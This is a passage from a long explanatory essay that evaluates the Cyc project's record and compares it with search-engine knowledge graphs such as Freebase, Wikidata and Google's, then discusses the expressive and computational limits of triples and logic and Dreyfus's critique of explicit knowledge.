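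It had never been much of a backup, then, but switching it off confirmed that Cyc could contain enough to prove a conclusion that none of its modules could reach. By 1995, Lenat had accepted this kind of loss in exchange for a richer language and more speed.

The modules also complicate Lenat and Feigenbaum's conjecture that intelligence needs more knowledge but no new reasoning methods. Cyc needed many methods, and the team often found them by showing human experts a slow chain of reasoning and asking how they avoided it. If these methods count as knowledge too, as Lenat could fairly argue, then the knowledge a machine needs includes a lot of special-purpose programming as well as facts about the world, and programmers have to supply it through the same slow interviews that made expert systems expensive.

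### Forecasts and results

Lenat made unusually specific predictions, which makes it possible to check them.

| Date | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 30,000 encyclopedia articles by 1993 | The team changed its target to unstated knowledge and had about a million assertions by 1995 |
| Around 1990 | Cyc learns more easily by reading than from people by about 1995 | People still checked every new general statement by hand in 2023 |
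| 2001 | 100 million assertions by 2007 | More than 25 million in 2021 |
| 2001 | Cyc has learned everything humanity knows by 2011, then runs its own experiments | Cycorp has published no evidence of either |

In 2016 Lenat attributed a new push to sell the system partly to "the doneness of Cyc". He said in MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) that most of the remaining work was on specialist knowledge in areas such as finance and oncology. If the common-sense part was essentially complete, Cyc should by then have been learning from text on its own, but it was not.

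The best-known figures for Cyc's size and cost come from the computer scientist Yuxi Liu, who put the project at about 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years and $200 million (quoted in Tsai, 2025, *Obituary for Cyc*). These largely match what Lenat and his company, Cycorp, have published. Lenat and Marcus also give 2,000 person-years, with "tens of millions" of assertions, and Cycorp's *Technology Overview* (2021) lists more than 25 million rules and assertions about 1.5 million concepts.

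Cyc's cost is less certain. In that document Cycorp calls it a "quarter-billion-dollar" effort, while Liu's estimate is $200 million. Elsewhere the company says $100 million went into Cyc in its first decade, but a 2002 figure for all spending up to then is only $60 million. None of these figures is audited, so people outside the company can probably do no better than a range of about $200 million to $250 million.

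Cyc took roughly ten times the labour and at least four times the money that Lenat and Feigenbaum had estimated for the hand-written stage.

The rate at which Cyc's assertions were written is more informative than the total. In 1995 Lenat reported about a million assertions after 100 person-years of work, or 10,000 per person-year. The later total of 30 million assertions in 2,000 person-years averages 15,000. These averages are rough because the hours include programming as well as writing, and Lenat warned that the number of assertions was a "red herring" because one good rule can replace a million narrow ones. The pace increased after 2015, when Lenat put the total at 15 million, but much of the later work was for particular customers, whose business rules may have been easier to encode than common sense.

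Even so, there is no sign in these figures that Cyc had begun to teach itself. Hiring more people did not help either. Lenat and Marcus report that total output generally fell when Cycorp tried larger teams, because the work became less coherent and the chains of management grew longer.

### What people used Cyc for

Cycorp has had many customers, including Goldman Sachs, the drug company GlaxoSmithKline and several American defence and intelligence agencies. Only two applications have detailed public descriptions.

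The first is the Terrorism Knowledge Base, which Cycorp built for the US government between 2004 and 2008. It held more than 200,000 assertions about some 2,000 terrorists, 700 groups and 6,500 attacks. An analyst typed a question in English, and Cyc offered fragments of CycL that might match it. The analyst selected the right ones, and Cyc combined them into a formal query and returned an answer with its reasoning. A lightly trained specialist could enter up to 100 assertions an hour, whereas each general rule had taken about 80 minutes to write in Cyc's early years. However, most of the entries were simple facts about who did what and when.

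Cyc's counter-terrorism work also produced some strange results. For a query about ways to attack the Hoover Dam, the system once returned a plan in which al-Qaeda trained a school of 1,000 dolphins to carry explosives.

The second application was at the Cleveland Clinic, an American hospital group, where doctors needed to find patients for heart research. One example query, reported in MIT Technology Review, was "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window". A pericardial window is an operation to drain fluid from around the heart. As with the terrorism system, the user picked from Cyc's suggested interpretations. According to a 2012 description, the clinic's wider system stored patient data as 120 million triples, so Cyc was working as a reasoning layer on top of a knowledge graph.

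The clinic project provides the best published evidence that general knowledge is reusable. In 2019 Lenat said that it had required 120,000 new assertions, about 0.5% of the knowledge base, and that 95% of the assertions Cyc used to answer the clinic's questions were already there. Cycorp gives other examples of reuse. It has applied one general rule, that narrowing a channel raises the pressure upstream, to oil pipelines, blood vessels and road traffic.

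Reuse saves work, but Lenat's figure doesn't show how much of the old knowledge was necessary. Someone could have tested this by removing the common-sense assertions, keeping the medical ones and counting how many questions the system still answered correctly. Cycorp doesn't seem to have published such a test. One former employee, writing anonymously online, suspected that ordinary database tools could have produced a large fraction of Cyc's results for some customers.

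Outsiders had few chances to find out for themselves what Cyc could do. In the early 2000s, Cycorp released a free subset of the knowledge base called OpenCyc, which Lenat hoped volunteers would help expand. OpenCyc lagged behind the full system, and its last version appeared in 2012. Cycorp withdrew it in 2017, explaining that people were mistaking it for Cyc itself. ResearchCyc, a larger version for researchers, closed around 2019.

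### The Project Halo exam

Cyc was tested on at least one exam that outsiders set and marked. But the common complaint that it never ran on public benchmarks seems to be true of the standard language and reasoning tests, for which Cycorp has not published scores.

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen funded Project Halo in the early 2000s to work towards a "Digital Aristotle", a program that could answer questions across the sciences and teach students. In the pilot, Cycorp competed with teams led by SRI International, a research institute in California, and Ontoprise, a German software company. Each team encoded about 70 pages of an advanced high-school chemistry syllabus. The systems then had to answer questions their builders had not seen and explain their answers, and chemists marked the results. Noah Friedland and colleagues reported in 2004 that all three systems had performed about as well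 as the median student.

That was impressive for its time, but it is weak evidence for Cyc's central idea. Neither of the other teams started with anything like Cyc's store of common sense, yet both did well. Chemistry problems may not require much common sense, in which case the exam was a poor test of what made Cyc different. People also translated the questions into formal language, so the exam did not test whether Cyc could understand them in English.

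### Did the idea fail, or just the project?

In 2015, the machine-learning researcher Pedro Domingos called Cyc "the most notorious failure in the history of AI", the harshest well-known verdict on the project. Domingos saw little value in any knowledge-based methods, but people who did value them were also disappointed. Ernest Davis, who has spent much of his career on common-sense reasoning, wrote in 2016 that the field generally regarded Cyc as "a very elaborate failure", and that this view was common even among specialists in knowledge representation.

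A year earlier, Davis and Gary Marcus had made the more careful criticism that outsiders could hardly tell what Cyc had accomplished, because nobody had published a systematic evaluation of it. They did not know how much of the knowledge base dealt with common sense rather than specialties such as medical records and terrorism, and they could find few published examples of Cyc reasoning about everyday matters. Davis suggested that Cycorp choose its own task and show Cyc excelling at it. Marcus was probably not hostile to the project, since he later wrote the 2023 paper with Lenat.

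Former staff have described working at the company in anonymous posts, which are hard to verify. One wrote that Lenat often believed Cyc had derived an answer from general principles when a programmer had actually stayed up late writing code for that demonstration. Another, who spent two summers there, left thinking that formal logic was a poor model of human thought.

Sympathetic readers have tended to defend Lenat's goal more than Cyc itself. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, Wolfram (2023) agrees "wholeheartedly" that AI needs a lot of built-in knowledge of the world, but he treats how to encode and use that knowledge as a separate question. Someone could share his view and still think that millions of hand-written logical statements were the wrong way to encode it.

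Secrecy plausibly explains some of the missing evidence. Cyc may have made expert systems less brittle for customers who never published their results, or it may have made no difference and a specialist program would have done just as well. Nobody outside Cycorp can tell, so the claim that broad common sense cures brittleness is largely untested.

Secrecy much less plausibly explains Cyc's failure to start learning by itself, because a company with a machine that could teach itself from the world's libraries would have had every reason to demonstrate it. Lenat had predicted that Cyc would start learning by itself once its knowledge base was big enough. He put the threshold at about 10 million facts in 1991, and in 1995 he described a million assertions as the "critical mass", but Cyc passed both without fulfilling the prediction.

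Lenat's defenders could say that the threshold was higher than he thought, or that Cycorp spent too much time on paying work. Lenat estimated in 2005 that perhaps half of the company's funding moved it in the right direction. Either explanation could be true, but the first makes his prediction very hard to test, because any failure can be blamed on too little knowledge. Lenat and Marcus acknowledged that Cyc still had trouble translating English sentences into CycL in 2023, which the hand-written knowledge was supposed to make possible.

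Cycorp is still based in Austin and sells what it calls "Machine Reasoning AI", including products for running hospitals and managing supply chains. It also offers Cyc as a "Knowledge Layer" for large companies. At a 2018 meeting of expert-system pioneers, a Cycorp speaker said the company was effectively in the expert-system business too, and was the last large company still in it.

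## Why did knowledge graphs succeed in search without leading to general AI?

While Cyc's staff wrote general rules, other people built much larger collections of simpler facts. Much of this work grew out of a proposal to make the World Wide Web usable by programs as well as people. *The Semantic Web* (Berners-Lee, Hendler and Lassila, 2001) describes an imagined brother and sister looking for a physical therapist for their mother. Their software agents compare clinics' locations, ratings, insurance plans and open appointments, then suggest times that suit both siblings.

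The agents would not have to read the clinics' web pages as a person does. An office manager at each clinic would use ordinary software to publish the opening hours and other details as triples, and shared ontologies would define the terms. Each thing and relation would also have its own web identifier, so that programs could not confuse two meanings of one word. Suppose a company hires clowns to visit its customers on their birthdays and gives the clowns the customers' billing addresses. Many of these are post office boxes, so the clowns go to post offices instead of homes. Separate identifiers for "billing address" and "street address" would prevent this mistake.

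Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web, did not present any of this as a route to general AI. The 2001 article says that the agents would not need intelligence on the scale of HAL, the talking computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and that the computer would not truly understand the information. Berners-Lee's *What the Semantic Web can represent* includes the heading "A Semantic Web is not Artificial Intelligence".

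The agents were slow to arrive. Shadbolt, Berners-Lee and Hall acknowledged this in *The Semantic Web Revisited* (2006), but replied to critics that agents could flourish only once the technical standards were in place. Progress was probably also slow because the office manager had little to gain from the extra work until many other people had done it too.

### Who supplied the facts?

The large graphs that followed got around this problem by reusing information that people had already compiled for other purposes. DBpedia used software to convert the fact boxes in Wikipedia articles into triples. A start-up called Metaweb launched Freebase, which combined volunteers' contributions with imported databases. Google bought Metaweb in 2010 and used Freebase as one source for its Knowledge Graph, along with Wikipedia and the CIA World Factbook.

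Google later licensed data on music, sports and television. It also reads special codes that website owners add to their pages, for example to announce events. The Semantic Web's founders had wanted website owners to add similar codes, and owners now had a better reason to do so, because the codes could affect what people saw in search results.

Wikidata started with €1.3 million in donations, some of it from Google, and relied on volunteers and on bots that imported other databases. In 2014 Google announced that it would close Freebase in favour of Wikidata.

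| Graph | Launched | Main sources of facts | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia | 2007 | Wikipedia's fact boxes | Over 850 million triples (2021) |
| Freebase | 2007 | Volunteers and imported databases | 637 million facts about 40 million entities (2014) |
| Google Knowledge Graph | 2012 | Public and licensed databases, websites and their owners | Over 500 billion facts about 5 billion entities (2020) |
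| Wikidata | 2012 | Volunteers and bots | Over 123 million entries (October 2026) |

An entity here is a person, place or thing with its own node. Google published its entity count in May 2020 and does not seem to have updated it. Search Engine Land's *Google's great clarity cleanup* gives an outside tracker's estimate that Google deleted over 3 billion entities, or 6.26% of the total, in June 2025. If that is right, the graph held roughly 50 billion entities before the deletion.

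A graph's size is a poor guide to how much of the world it covers. *Wikidata Graph Split and how we address major challenges* (Bluerasberry, 2026) reports that about a third of Wikidata's items were records of scholarly articles. Its most common relation, "cites work", appears more than 313 million times. The old query software could not handle this much data, so in January 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation finished moving the article records to a separate query service. Bluerasberry, who works on a tool that the split affected, says that Wikidata had been turning away uploads and partnerships for ten years. The foundation plans to move to new software by mid-2027.

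### How a search engine uses a graph

Software does most of the work before anyone types a query, by merging records from different sources. *Industry-Scale Knowledge Graphs*, an article by engineers at Microsoft, Google, Facebook, eBay and IBM, points out that Wikipedia alone has 200 Will Smiths. Microsoft's search engine, Bing, builds its result for the actor from 108,000 facts on 41 websites, and it has to work out which of them are about the right man. If a film site and a music site give the same date of birth for a Will Smith, the entries are probably about the same person, and the program can attach both sets of facts to one node. A wrong match would add facts about someone else to the actor's node.

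Sources also contradict one another. Facebook's system drops claims when confidence in them is too low, or keeps the conflicting claims and records the source of each. Google runs general checks, such as whether painters existed before their paintings. This check resembles the common-sense rules that Cyc's staff wrote, but Google uses it to catch bad data.

A search engine has to match a query to the entity the user means. Google's *Introducing the Knowledge Graph*, the 2012 launch announcement, uses the example of "taj mahal", which could mean the monument, a Grammy-winning musician, a casino or the nearest Indian restaurant. Another word in the query, such as "albums", might make the meaning clear. Otherwise, Google could show links for the different meanings and let the user click on one.

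The engine then fetches facts from the chosen node. It needs only one to answer Google's example, "How tall is the Eiffel Tower?" If the query is just a name, the engine has to choose which facts to display, and Google bases this choice on what other people have searched for. People want to know which books Charles Dickens wrote, but they are more interested in Frank Lloyd Wright's buildings than in his books. In 2012 the facts Google displayed about Tom Cruise answered 37% of the next queries people made about him.

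Google's knowledge graph was a far greater commercial success than Cyc. By 2016, Google reported that the graph was helping to answer about a third of the company's 100 billion monthly searches.

Yet deciding what a name refers to remained difficult. The engineers found it almost surprising that this was still one of the industry's top problems after years of research. In medical records, for example, "NHL" usually means non-Hodgkin lymphoma, but it could mean the National Hockey League if the patient is a player. A graph can list both meanings, but the system still has to use the context to choose between them.

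### Most people in Freebase had no birthplace

*Knowledge Vault* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2014) reported that in October 2013, 71% of the people in Freebase had no recorded place of birth and 75% had no nationality. Volunteers and existing databases mostly covered the best-known facts about the best-known things. Coverage was also geographically uneven. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Geographic Knowledge in Freebase* (2014) found that the United States accounted for over 45% of the place names, and that Massachusetts had far more than China.

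Dong and colleagues at Google tried to fill such gaps automatically. Their software extracted 1.6 billion candidate triples from the web and estimated the probability that each was true. Ordinary text yielded 330 million candidates, but only about 7 million, or 2%, had an estimated probability of at least 90%. The structure of web pages, such as the position of a name relative to a label, yielded 94 million candidates with a probability that high.

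The researchers then checked the candidates against patterns in Freebase. Suppose a web page says Barack Obama was born in Kenya, and Freebase has no birthplace for him. The program can still treat the claim as unlikely, because Freebase records that he was president of the United States. This extra evidence raised the number of high-confidence triples from about 100 million to 271 million, about a third of which were new to Freebase.

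This gives some support to Lenat and Feigenbaum's view that a machine reads better if it already has knowledge. But Freebase contained mainly facts about named things, and the program learned the patterns in those facts statistically, so nobody had to write rules about, for example, where presidents are born.

### Billions of facts, but little common sense

Facts about named things are unusually easy to collect. Someone has usually recorded them already, people can check them against a source, and contributors can work on different entities without having to agree on much. Gaps do little harm, because a missing birthplace just leaves a blank in the search results. Common-sense knowledge, such as the fact that people are awake when they eat, has none of these advantages. Search companies also had little reason to collect it, because hardly anyone searches for it.

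In *Commonsense Knowledge in Wikidata*, Ilievski, Szekely and Schwabe (2020) measured how little of Wikidata is common sense. They discarded statements about named things, rare words and specialist subjects, then counted the rest. "Houses have rooms" would be kept, but the number of rooms at Versailles would not.

Only 101,771 of Wikidata's 1.1 billion edges, or about one in 11,000, counted as common-sense knowledge. More than 70% of these assigned something to a category, such as happiness to positive emotions, and only 651 were about causes. ConceptNet, a graph built specifically for common-sense knowledge, was over 30 times larger than this part of Wikidata.

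The crude filter identified named things by their capital letters and missed general knowledge that a program might infer from many individual facts, such as that everyone has exactly one birthplace. The true share is therefore probably higher, but it would have to be hundreds of times higher to reach even a few per cent.

Lenat thought search companies had collected the wrong kind of knowledge. His *Sometimes the Veneer of Intelligence is Not Enough* (2017) compared the 70 billion facts Google then had with Cyc's 15 million entries, most of which were general, such as "If you own something, you own all its parts". He argued that Google could answer 70 billion questions with its 70 billion facts, while Cyc could answer "trillions of trillions of trillions" by reasoning a few steps from its entries.

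Lenat's main example was that Google could not answer a question about the height of the US president in office when Donald Trump was born. He had to look up Trump's date of birth, then who was president that day, then Harry Truman's height.

This example is weaker than it looks. A graph can hold all three facts, and a query can join them, much as the query about Pierre Curie's wife joined a marriage to a birthplace. The query must also compare a date with the start and end of a presidency, which ordinary query software can do. Google may well have had difficulty turning the English question into the right query. Because queries can join facts, 70 billion facts can answer far more than 70 billion questions.

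Another of Lenat's examples supports his case better: "Fred was mad at Sam because he stole his lunch." Readers understand that Sam took the lunch and that Fred probably didn't find out until he went to get it. They rely on general knowledge about anger, theft and lunch. A larger collection of facts about famous people would not help, because Fred and Sam are not in any database. Lenat still thought Cyc needed specific facts, such as Trump's date of birth, but he expected it to look them up elsewhere. Even on his account, then, the two kinds of store were complementary.

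### The Open Knowledge Network

Governments are still investing in graphs of specific facts. On 25 September 2026 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) opened its Open Knowledge Network to the public. It links 43 knowledge graphs containing tens of billions of facts about health, the environment, justice, manufacturing and national security. Many of these datasets used to be in separate systems that could not easily exchange information.

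In its launch announcement, NSF says the network is meant to "complement" current AI models by giving them facts that people can verify and trace to a source. This is nearly the same as the resource claim. NSF also makes a more ambitious claim, that the network's deeper value is to give AI systems a shared and auditable "representation of the world" on which to reason and act. This is closer to Lenat's ambitions, but NSF is still describing an addition to existing AI systems. Experiments are needed to determine whether such additions improve a language model's answers.

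### Is this evidence against the foundation claim?

Search graphs refute only the crudest version of the foundation claim, that any large enough store of facts will produce general intelligence. Google's graph had about 20,000 times as many facts in 2020 as Cyc had assertions in 2021, and it was still used mainly to look things up. Lenat never held that version of the claim, and he arguably predicted the outcome, since he thought that specific facts without general knowledge were no substitute for understanding.

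The success of knowledge graphs in search casts doubt on the idea that better organization could have rescued Cyc. Google and Wikidata largely overcame the knowledge acquisition bottleneck for facts about named things by importing databases and spreading the work among thousands of people. This was possible because most of those facts were already written down. By Lenat's own account, common sense is what writers leave out, so there was no comparable collection to import. Projects such as ConceptNet and ATOMIC had to gather it from volunteers or paid workers.

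The resource claim fits the record much better. Graphs are very useful when a question is about a named thing and somebody has recorded the answer. Building and querying them both involve interpreting language, but people can do some of it. Wikidata's volunteers read the sources themselves, and a person who clicked on the musician instead of the monument did the hardest part of the interpreting for the search engine.

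## What can a graph of facts express, and what does it leave out?

The sentence "John gave Mary a book last August" connects a giver, a recipient, an object and a date, but a triple holds only two things and one relation. The triple (John, gave, book), for example, leaves out Mary and the date.

Splitting the sentence into several triples about John doesn't work either. Suppose a graph contains (John, gave, book), (John, gave to, Mary) and (John, gave in, August 2026). John then gives Ahmed a scarf in December, and somebody adds three more triples in the same way. Nothing in the graph now shows whether Mary received the book or the scarf.

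The usual solution is to give the event its own node, as Cyc's builders did in CycL. The sentence then takes six triples:

- (gift 1, is a, giving)
- (gift 1, giver, John)
- (gift 1, recipient, Mary)
- (gift 1, object given, book 1)
- (gift 1, date, August 2026)
- (book 1, is a, book)

The scarf belongs to a second node, gift 2, so the two sets of details stay apart. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets the web's technical standards, describes this method in its guide *Defining N-ary Relations on the Semantic Web* (2006). Its example is a purchase, with edges to the buyer, the seller, the book, the price and the reason for buying it.

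This makes questions more complicated. To find out who gave Mary a book, a program has to match five triples with three unknowns: the gift, the book and the giver. It also can't find Mary by looking at John's direct connections, because the only path between them runs through the gift. And it can't infer that Mary had the book afterwards unless somebody adds a rule about what giving does.

### What else plain triples leave out

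RDF is the standard format for triples on the web. W3C's *RDF 1.2 Concepts and Abstract Data Model* (2026) treats a graph as a set of claims joined by "and". Many ordinary statements don't fit this pattern without some addition:

| Kind of statement | Example | Usual repair |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | Stephen Hawking did not win the Nobel Prize in Physics | Record the negative fact, or mark the list of winners as complete |
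| "All" | Every purchase has exactly one buyer | Add an ontology or a rule |
| "Some" | Bill has a male cousin | Add an unnamed node |
| "Or" | Bill or George is Sue's parent | Use a richer logic |
| Default | Birds fly, but penguins do not | Let the narrower category override the broader one |
| Belief | Bob thinks Alice's surname is Liddell | Put one triple inside another |
| Uncertainty | Christine probably has a breast tumour | Add a node for the diagnosis, with a probability |
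| Change over time | George C. Scott was married to Colleen Dewhurst from 1960 to 1965 | Attach dates to the edge |

Negative facts are hard to record partly because there are so many of them. Nobody could list everything that Hawking did not win, so a graph can record only the few negative facts that people might ask about. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) reports that most current knowledge bases cannot record even those.

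RDF can express "some" with an unnamed node, which means that something with the given relations exists. Expressing "all" requires an ontology or a rule language, and simple rule languages can't express "or". If we know only that Bill or George is Sue's parent, an edge to either man might be wrong, and leaving out both edges loses the information.

Levesque and Brachman (1985) argue in *A Fundamental Tradeoff in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* that the main reason to use a richer logic for everyday knowledge is that it lets us leave details unspecified. They write that a logic's expressive power determines "not so much what can be said, but what can be left unsaid".

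Graphs handle simple defaults fairly well. To find an elephant's colour, a program can search upwards from the animal's node through its categories and stop at the first colour it finds. An albino elephant gets the right colour because the search reaches "albino elephant" before "elephant", where the colour is grey. In the same way, the fact that penguins don't fly can override the default that birds do. But if an animal belongs to two categories with conflicting defaults and neither category is narrower than the other, the answer may depend on which one the program searches first.

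Beliefs cause a different problem, because adding a triple to a graph asserts it as a fact. If we know only that Bob believes Alice's surname is Liddell, adding (Alice, surname, Liddell) would assert more than we know. RDF 1.2 lets people put a triple inside another triple without asserting the inner one. A 2025 W3C tutorial uses (moon, made of, cheese) as an example of such an inner triple.

In principle, people can nest triples to record beliefs about beliefs, but storing a belief is easier than reasoning about it. RDF 1.2 deliberately leaves the connection to the inner triple open, so it could be a belief, a claim, or an event that made the inner triple true. To predict a person's behaviour, a program would also need rules about how people act on their beliefs.

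### Extra details on edges

Wikidata attaches dates and many other details directly to edges. These attachments, called qualifiers, mean it doesn't need a separate node for every marriage or job. Falquet and Aljalbout (2026), in *Understanding Wikidata Qualifiers*, found them on about 20% of Wikidata's 1.62 billion statements.

Some qualifiers only add detail, but others change what a statement means. For example, Wikidata lists IBM's German site as the company's official website, with a qualifier limiting this to Germany. A program that ignored the qualifier could send an American customer to the wrong site. If it ignored a qualifier marking a statement as uncertain, it would treat the statement as fact.

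Qualifiers also complicate inference. Suppose a graph records a marriage that lasted from 1960 to 1965 and gives the wife's address from 1963 to 1970. A rule that married couples live together should place the husband at that address only from 1963 to 1965. The rule has to calculate when the two periods overlap, and rules about places or probabilities need their own calculations.

### Is a missing fact false or unknown?

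Razniewski and colleagues show how much depends on the choice between the closed-world and open-world assumptions. They imagine a small knowledge base that records Marie Curie's Polish citizenship and no other. Here is how a program would answer three questions:

| Question | If missing means false | If missing means unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Was Curie a Polish citizen? | Yes | Yes |
| Was Curie an Australian citizen? | No | Unknown |
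| Which prizewinners were not US citizens? | Curie and everyone else with no recorded US citizenship | An empty list |

Treating missing facts as false gives the right answer about Australia, but it would also make the program wrongly answer that Curie was not a French citizen. Treating them as unknown avoids this mistake, but then the program can never answer "no" from a missing fact. The last answer is an empty list because any prizewinner might have an unrecorded US citizenship.

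Even counting depends on these assumptions. Levesque and Brachman describe a university database that lists two computer science courses, csc248 and csc373. If a user asks how many courses the department offers, ordinary database software returns two. This doesn't follow from the entries alone, since there could be other courses that nobody entered, or both codes could refer to the same course. The software counts entries, so its answer is reliable only if the list is complete and has no duplicates.

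One compromise is to record which parts of a knowledge base are complete. A company has a complete list of its employees, so a program can safely treat anyone not on it as a non-employee, while still treating a missing birthplace as unknown. Software can also find gaps by comparing the graph with text. If an article gives the number of people who have won the physics prize and the graph lists fewer, the graph is missing some winners.

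For some relations, though, nobody could say what a complete list would contain. Playing the violin was one of Albert Einstein's hobbies, but Razniewski and colleagues ask whether going for walks or eating chocolate should also count. A richer logic would not settle this, because the word "hobby" is itself vague.

### Why richer languages are slower

Suppose somebody adds two facts to the university database: at least one of csc148 and csc149 is a computer science course, and csc373 is the department's only course with an odd number. The second fact rules out csc149, so csc148 must be a computer science course, which brings the department's total to three. To work this out, a program has to consider the possibilities and eliminate one, rather than just count entries.

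Checking every possibility is easy with one "or", but each additional "or" doubles the number of possibilities. Brachman and Levesque (2005) point out in lecture slides that 30 separate either/or facts produce 2³⁰ combinations (about a billion). A program never has to search through these combinations if its language has no "or".

Brachman and Levesque (1984) found in *The Tractability of Subsumption in Frame-Based Description Languages* that a small change can have the same effect. They studied a simple language for describing categories, and the task of deciding whether one description covers another. For example, "a person whose friends are all doctors" covers "a person whose friends are all doctors with a specialty", because anyone who fits the second description also fits the first.

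In the basic version of the language, a program can compare two descriptions piece by piece. The time grows at most with the square of their length, so doubling the length makes the comparison take up to about four times as long.

Brachman and Levesque then added one feature, which lets a description pick out only some of a person's friends or children, such as the rich ones. If a person's children are all rich, and the rich ones are all surgeons, then all the children must be doctors. But a program can discover this only by combining both parts of the description.

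This one feature has been proven to make comparing descriptions intractable in general. The proof translates problems in basic logic, which involve "and", "or" and "not", into pairs of descriptions, so a fast way to compare descriptions would also solve the logic problems fast. Those problems are co-NP-complete, and computer scientists strongly believe that no method can solve all such problems without the time growing explosively in the worst cases.

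Brachman and Levesque called this a "computational cliff" and found that it is hard to predict where the cliff will be. Allowing descriptions like "a person with at least two grandchildren" did not make the basic language intractable, though it looks just as risky. Nebel (1988) later argued that complete reasoning is intractable for any nontrivial description language.

These results concern the worst case, and a program may answer most questions quickly. But Levesque and Brachman worried about systems that have to act on the answers. A robot that needs to know whether it is raining must not get stuck on an unexpectedly hard question. It could stop after a time limit and answer "unknown", but then it would be very hard to say in advance which conclusions it would reach.

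### Why higher-order logic has no complete proof procedure

First-order logic allows statements about all or some things, such as "every Swede has a mother". No program can always decide whether a statement in this logic follows from others, but Kurt Gödel proved in 1929 that the logic has a complete proof procedure, meaning everything that follows from a set of statements can be proved from them. A program can find any proof by searching long enough, but if no proof exists, it may search forever.

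Second-order logic also allows statements about all properties of things, and higher-order logic, which CycL uses, goes further still. Neither can have a complete proof procedure. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Second-order and Higher-order Logic* (2019) explains this using the principle of induction for whole numbers:

∀X ((X(0) ∧ ∀n (X(n) → X(n + 1))) → ∀n X(n))

In words, take any property X. If zero has it, and if the next number has it whenever a number does, then every whole number has it. The rest of the argument goes as follows:

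1. Together with a few other axioms, this principle describes the whole numbers so exactly that every true statement of arithmetic follows.
2. A complete proof procedure would therefore let a program list every truth of arithmetic and no falsehoods.
3. Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that no program can do this.

Logicians can get completeness back by letting X range over a restricted collection of properties instead of all of them. But then the axioms no longer describe the whole numbers exactly, which was the advantage of second-order logic.

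This result matters less for common sense than it might seem. A system doesn't need every truth of arithmetic to work out whether Wellington outlived Napoleon, and people can't list all those truths either. The practical problem with a rich logic is that ordinary conclusions can take too long to find, which is why Cyc's builders added their specialized modules.

### Are knowledge graphs a "local maximum"?

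In the abstract of his talk *Knowledge Graphs ++*, Lenat described knowledge graphs as powerful but a "technological local maximum". People could keep making them bigger and faster without getting much closer to human-level reasoning. To make further progress, they would first have to accept a slower system, as Cyc's team did "kicking and screaming".

Cycorp's *Technology Overview* makes a similar case. Cyc's rule that narrowing a pipe raises the pressure upstream is a single CycL statement relating seven things. Cycorp accepts that somebody could probably translate all of English into the "three-word sentences" of a knowledge graph, but expects the result would be almost impossible to understand.

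If Cycorp is right that this translation is possible, the main problem with graphs is reasoning over them, not storing facts in them. People can put "not" and "or" into a graph by giving each its own node, but ordinary graph software would treat a node labelled "not" like any other. To draw the right conclusions, a program needs rules for negation, and if it handles a rich enough logic, it will reason just as slowly over a graph as over any other format.

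One reply to Lenat is that people choose simple graphs because they are fast and need little computation. Levesque and Brachman note that a program can answer many questions about a semantic network just by following its edges. Cyc itself uses this shortcut for questions such as whether Austin is in the Milky Way.

Simple graphs are also easier for large groups to maintain. Falquet and Aljalbout say that choosing the right qualifier has become overwhelming for Wikidata's contributors. Contributors had used roughly 2,200 relations as qualifiers, 881 of them in violation of Wikidata's rules about where they could appear. Agreeing on even a modest extension can be slow. According to KGC's *RDF 1.2 Status Report* (2026), the people designing RDF 1.2 "labored hard" to reconcile different views about triples inside triples and reached agreement only in 2025.

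Lenat partly accepted this reply. He ends his abstract by comparing knowledge graphs and their alternatives to tools, saying it would be painful to build a house without a saw or with only a saw.

He was probably right that plain graphs, which are restricted to triples, give up too much expressive power for general reasoning. But his argument also assumes that people can build a more expressive system that works. Cyc's richer logic did not enable it to learn by itself from text, and its record provides little evidence that more expressive power was the main thing missing.

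### Do these limits apply to all explicit knowledge?

Most of the limits in the table of repairs apply to plain triples. CycL also represents knowledge explicitly, but it can express negation, "or", exceptions and nested beliefs. These limits are therefore a reason to doubt that a graph is an adequate form for the knowledge, but not that the knowledge should be explicit.

The speed problem affects any system that has to reach every correct conclusion from incomplete information, whatever form its knowledge takes. Levesque and Brachman point out that storing knowledge in English would not avoid it, because English can express at least as much as first-order logic. People avoid it by reasoning imperfectly. Levesque and Brachman suggest that someone reading a geography book can handle very few "or" statements before needing the kind of effort a logic puzzle takes. A program with explicit knowledge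 can also take shortcuts, as Cyc does.

Some knowledge is hard to put into statements of any kind. Lenat and Marcus concede that it may be impossible to express even in English what a cat looks like or how to use a can opener. Razniewski and colleagues leave knowledge of scent, rhythm and touch out of their survey for a similar reason. A richer logic would not help much, so these examples count against a general AI made entirely of written statements. They are less of a problem for Lenat and Feigenbaum's original position, which was only that "much" of a system's knowledge had to be explicit.

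## Can a fixed store of knowledge fit every situation?

Even if someone wrote down everything an ordinary adult knows, a program would still have to find the few statements that matter at a given moment. Bar-Hillel asked McCarthy about this problem in 1958. Most AI researchers saw it as an engineering problem, but the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that adding more knowledge could never solve it, because only someone who already understands a situation can use knowledge in it.

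### Dreyfus's regress

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Dreyfus gives the example of betting on a horse race. A program might do quite well with facts from the racing form, such as each horse's age and past results. But now and then the result depends on something else, such as a horse's allergy to goldenrod or a quarrel between the jockey and the owner. A person who hears about the quarrel can see that it might matter, but a program needs a rule for that. Since most quarrels don't affect horse races, it also needs a rule for recognizing the ones that do.

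The general argument has four steps:

1. A fact or rule is useful only in some situations.
2. To use it properly, a program must recognize which situation it is in.
3. If all its knowledge is explicit, it can do this only by applying more rules to the situation's features.
4. Which features matter depends on a wider situation, which the program must also recognize.

Step 4 leads back to step 2, which creates what Dreyfus called "a regress of contexts". People do manage to act, so Dreyfus concluded that they grasp situations without relying on rules, because having a body, skills and concerns makes some things stand out as important.

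Critics of the argument can reject step 4. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* describes researchers who expect the regress to stop after a few levels, at contexts that a program can recognize with fixed tests. Dreyfus's supporters reply that this has worked only in narrow domains such as chess, where the designers know in advance everything that could be relevant.

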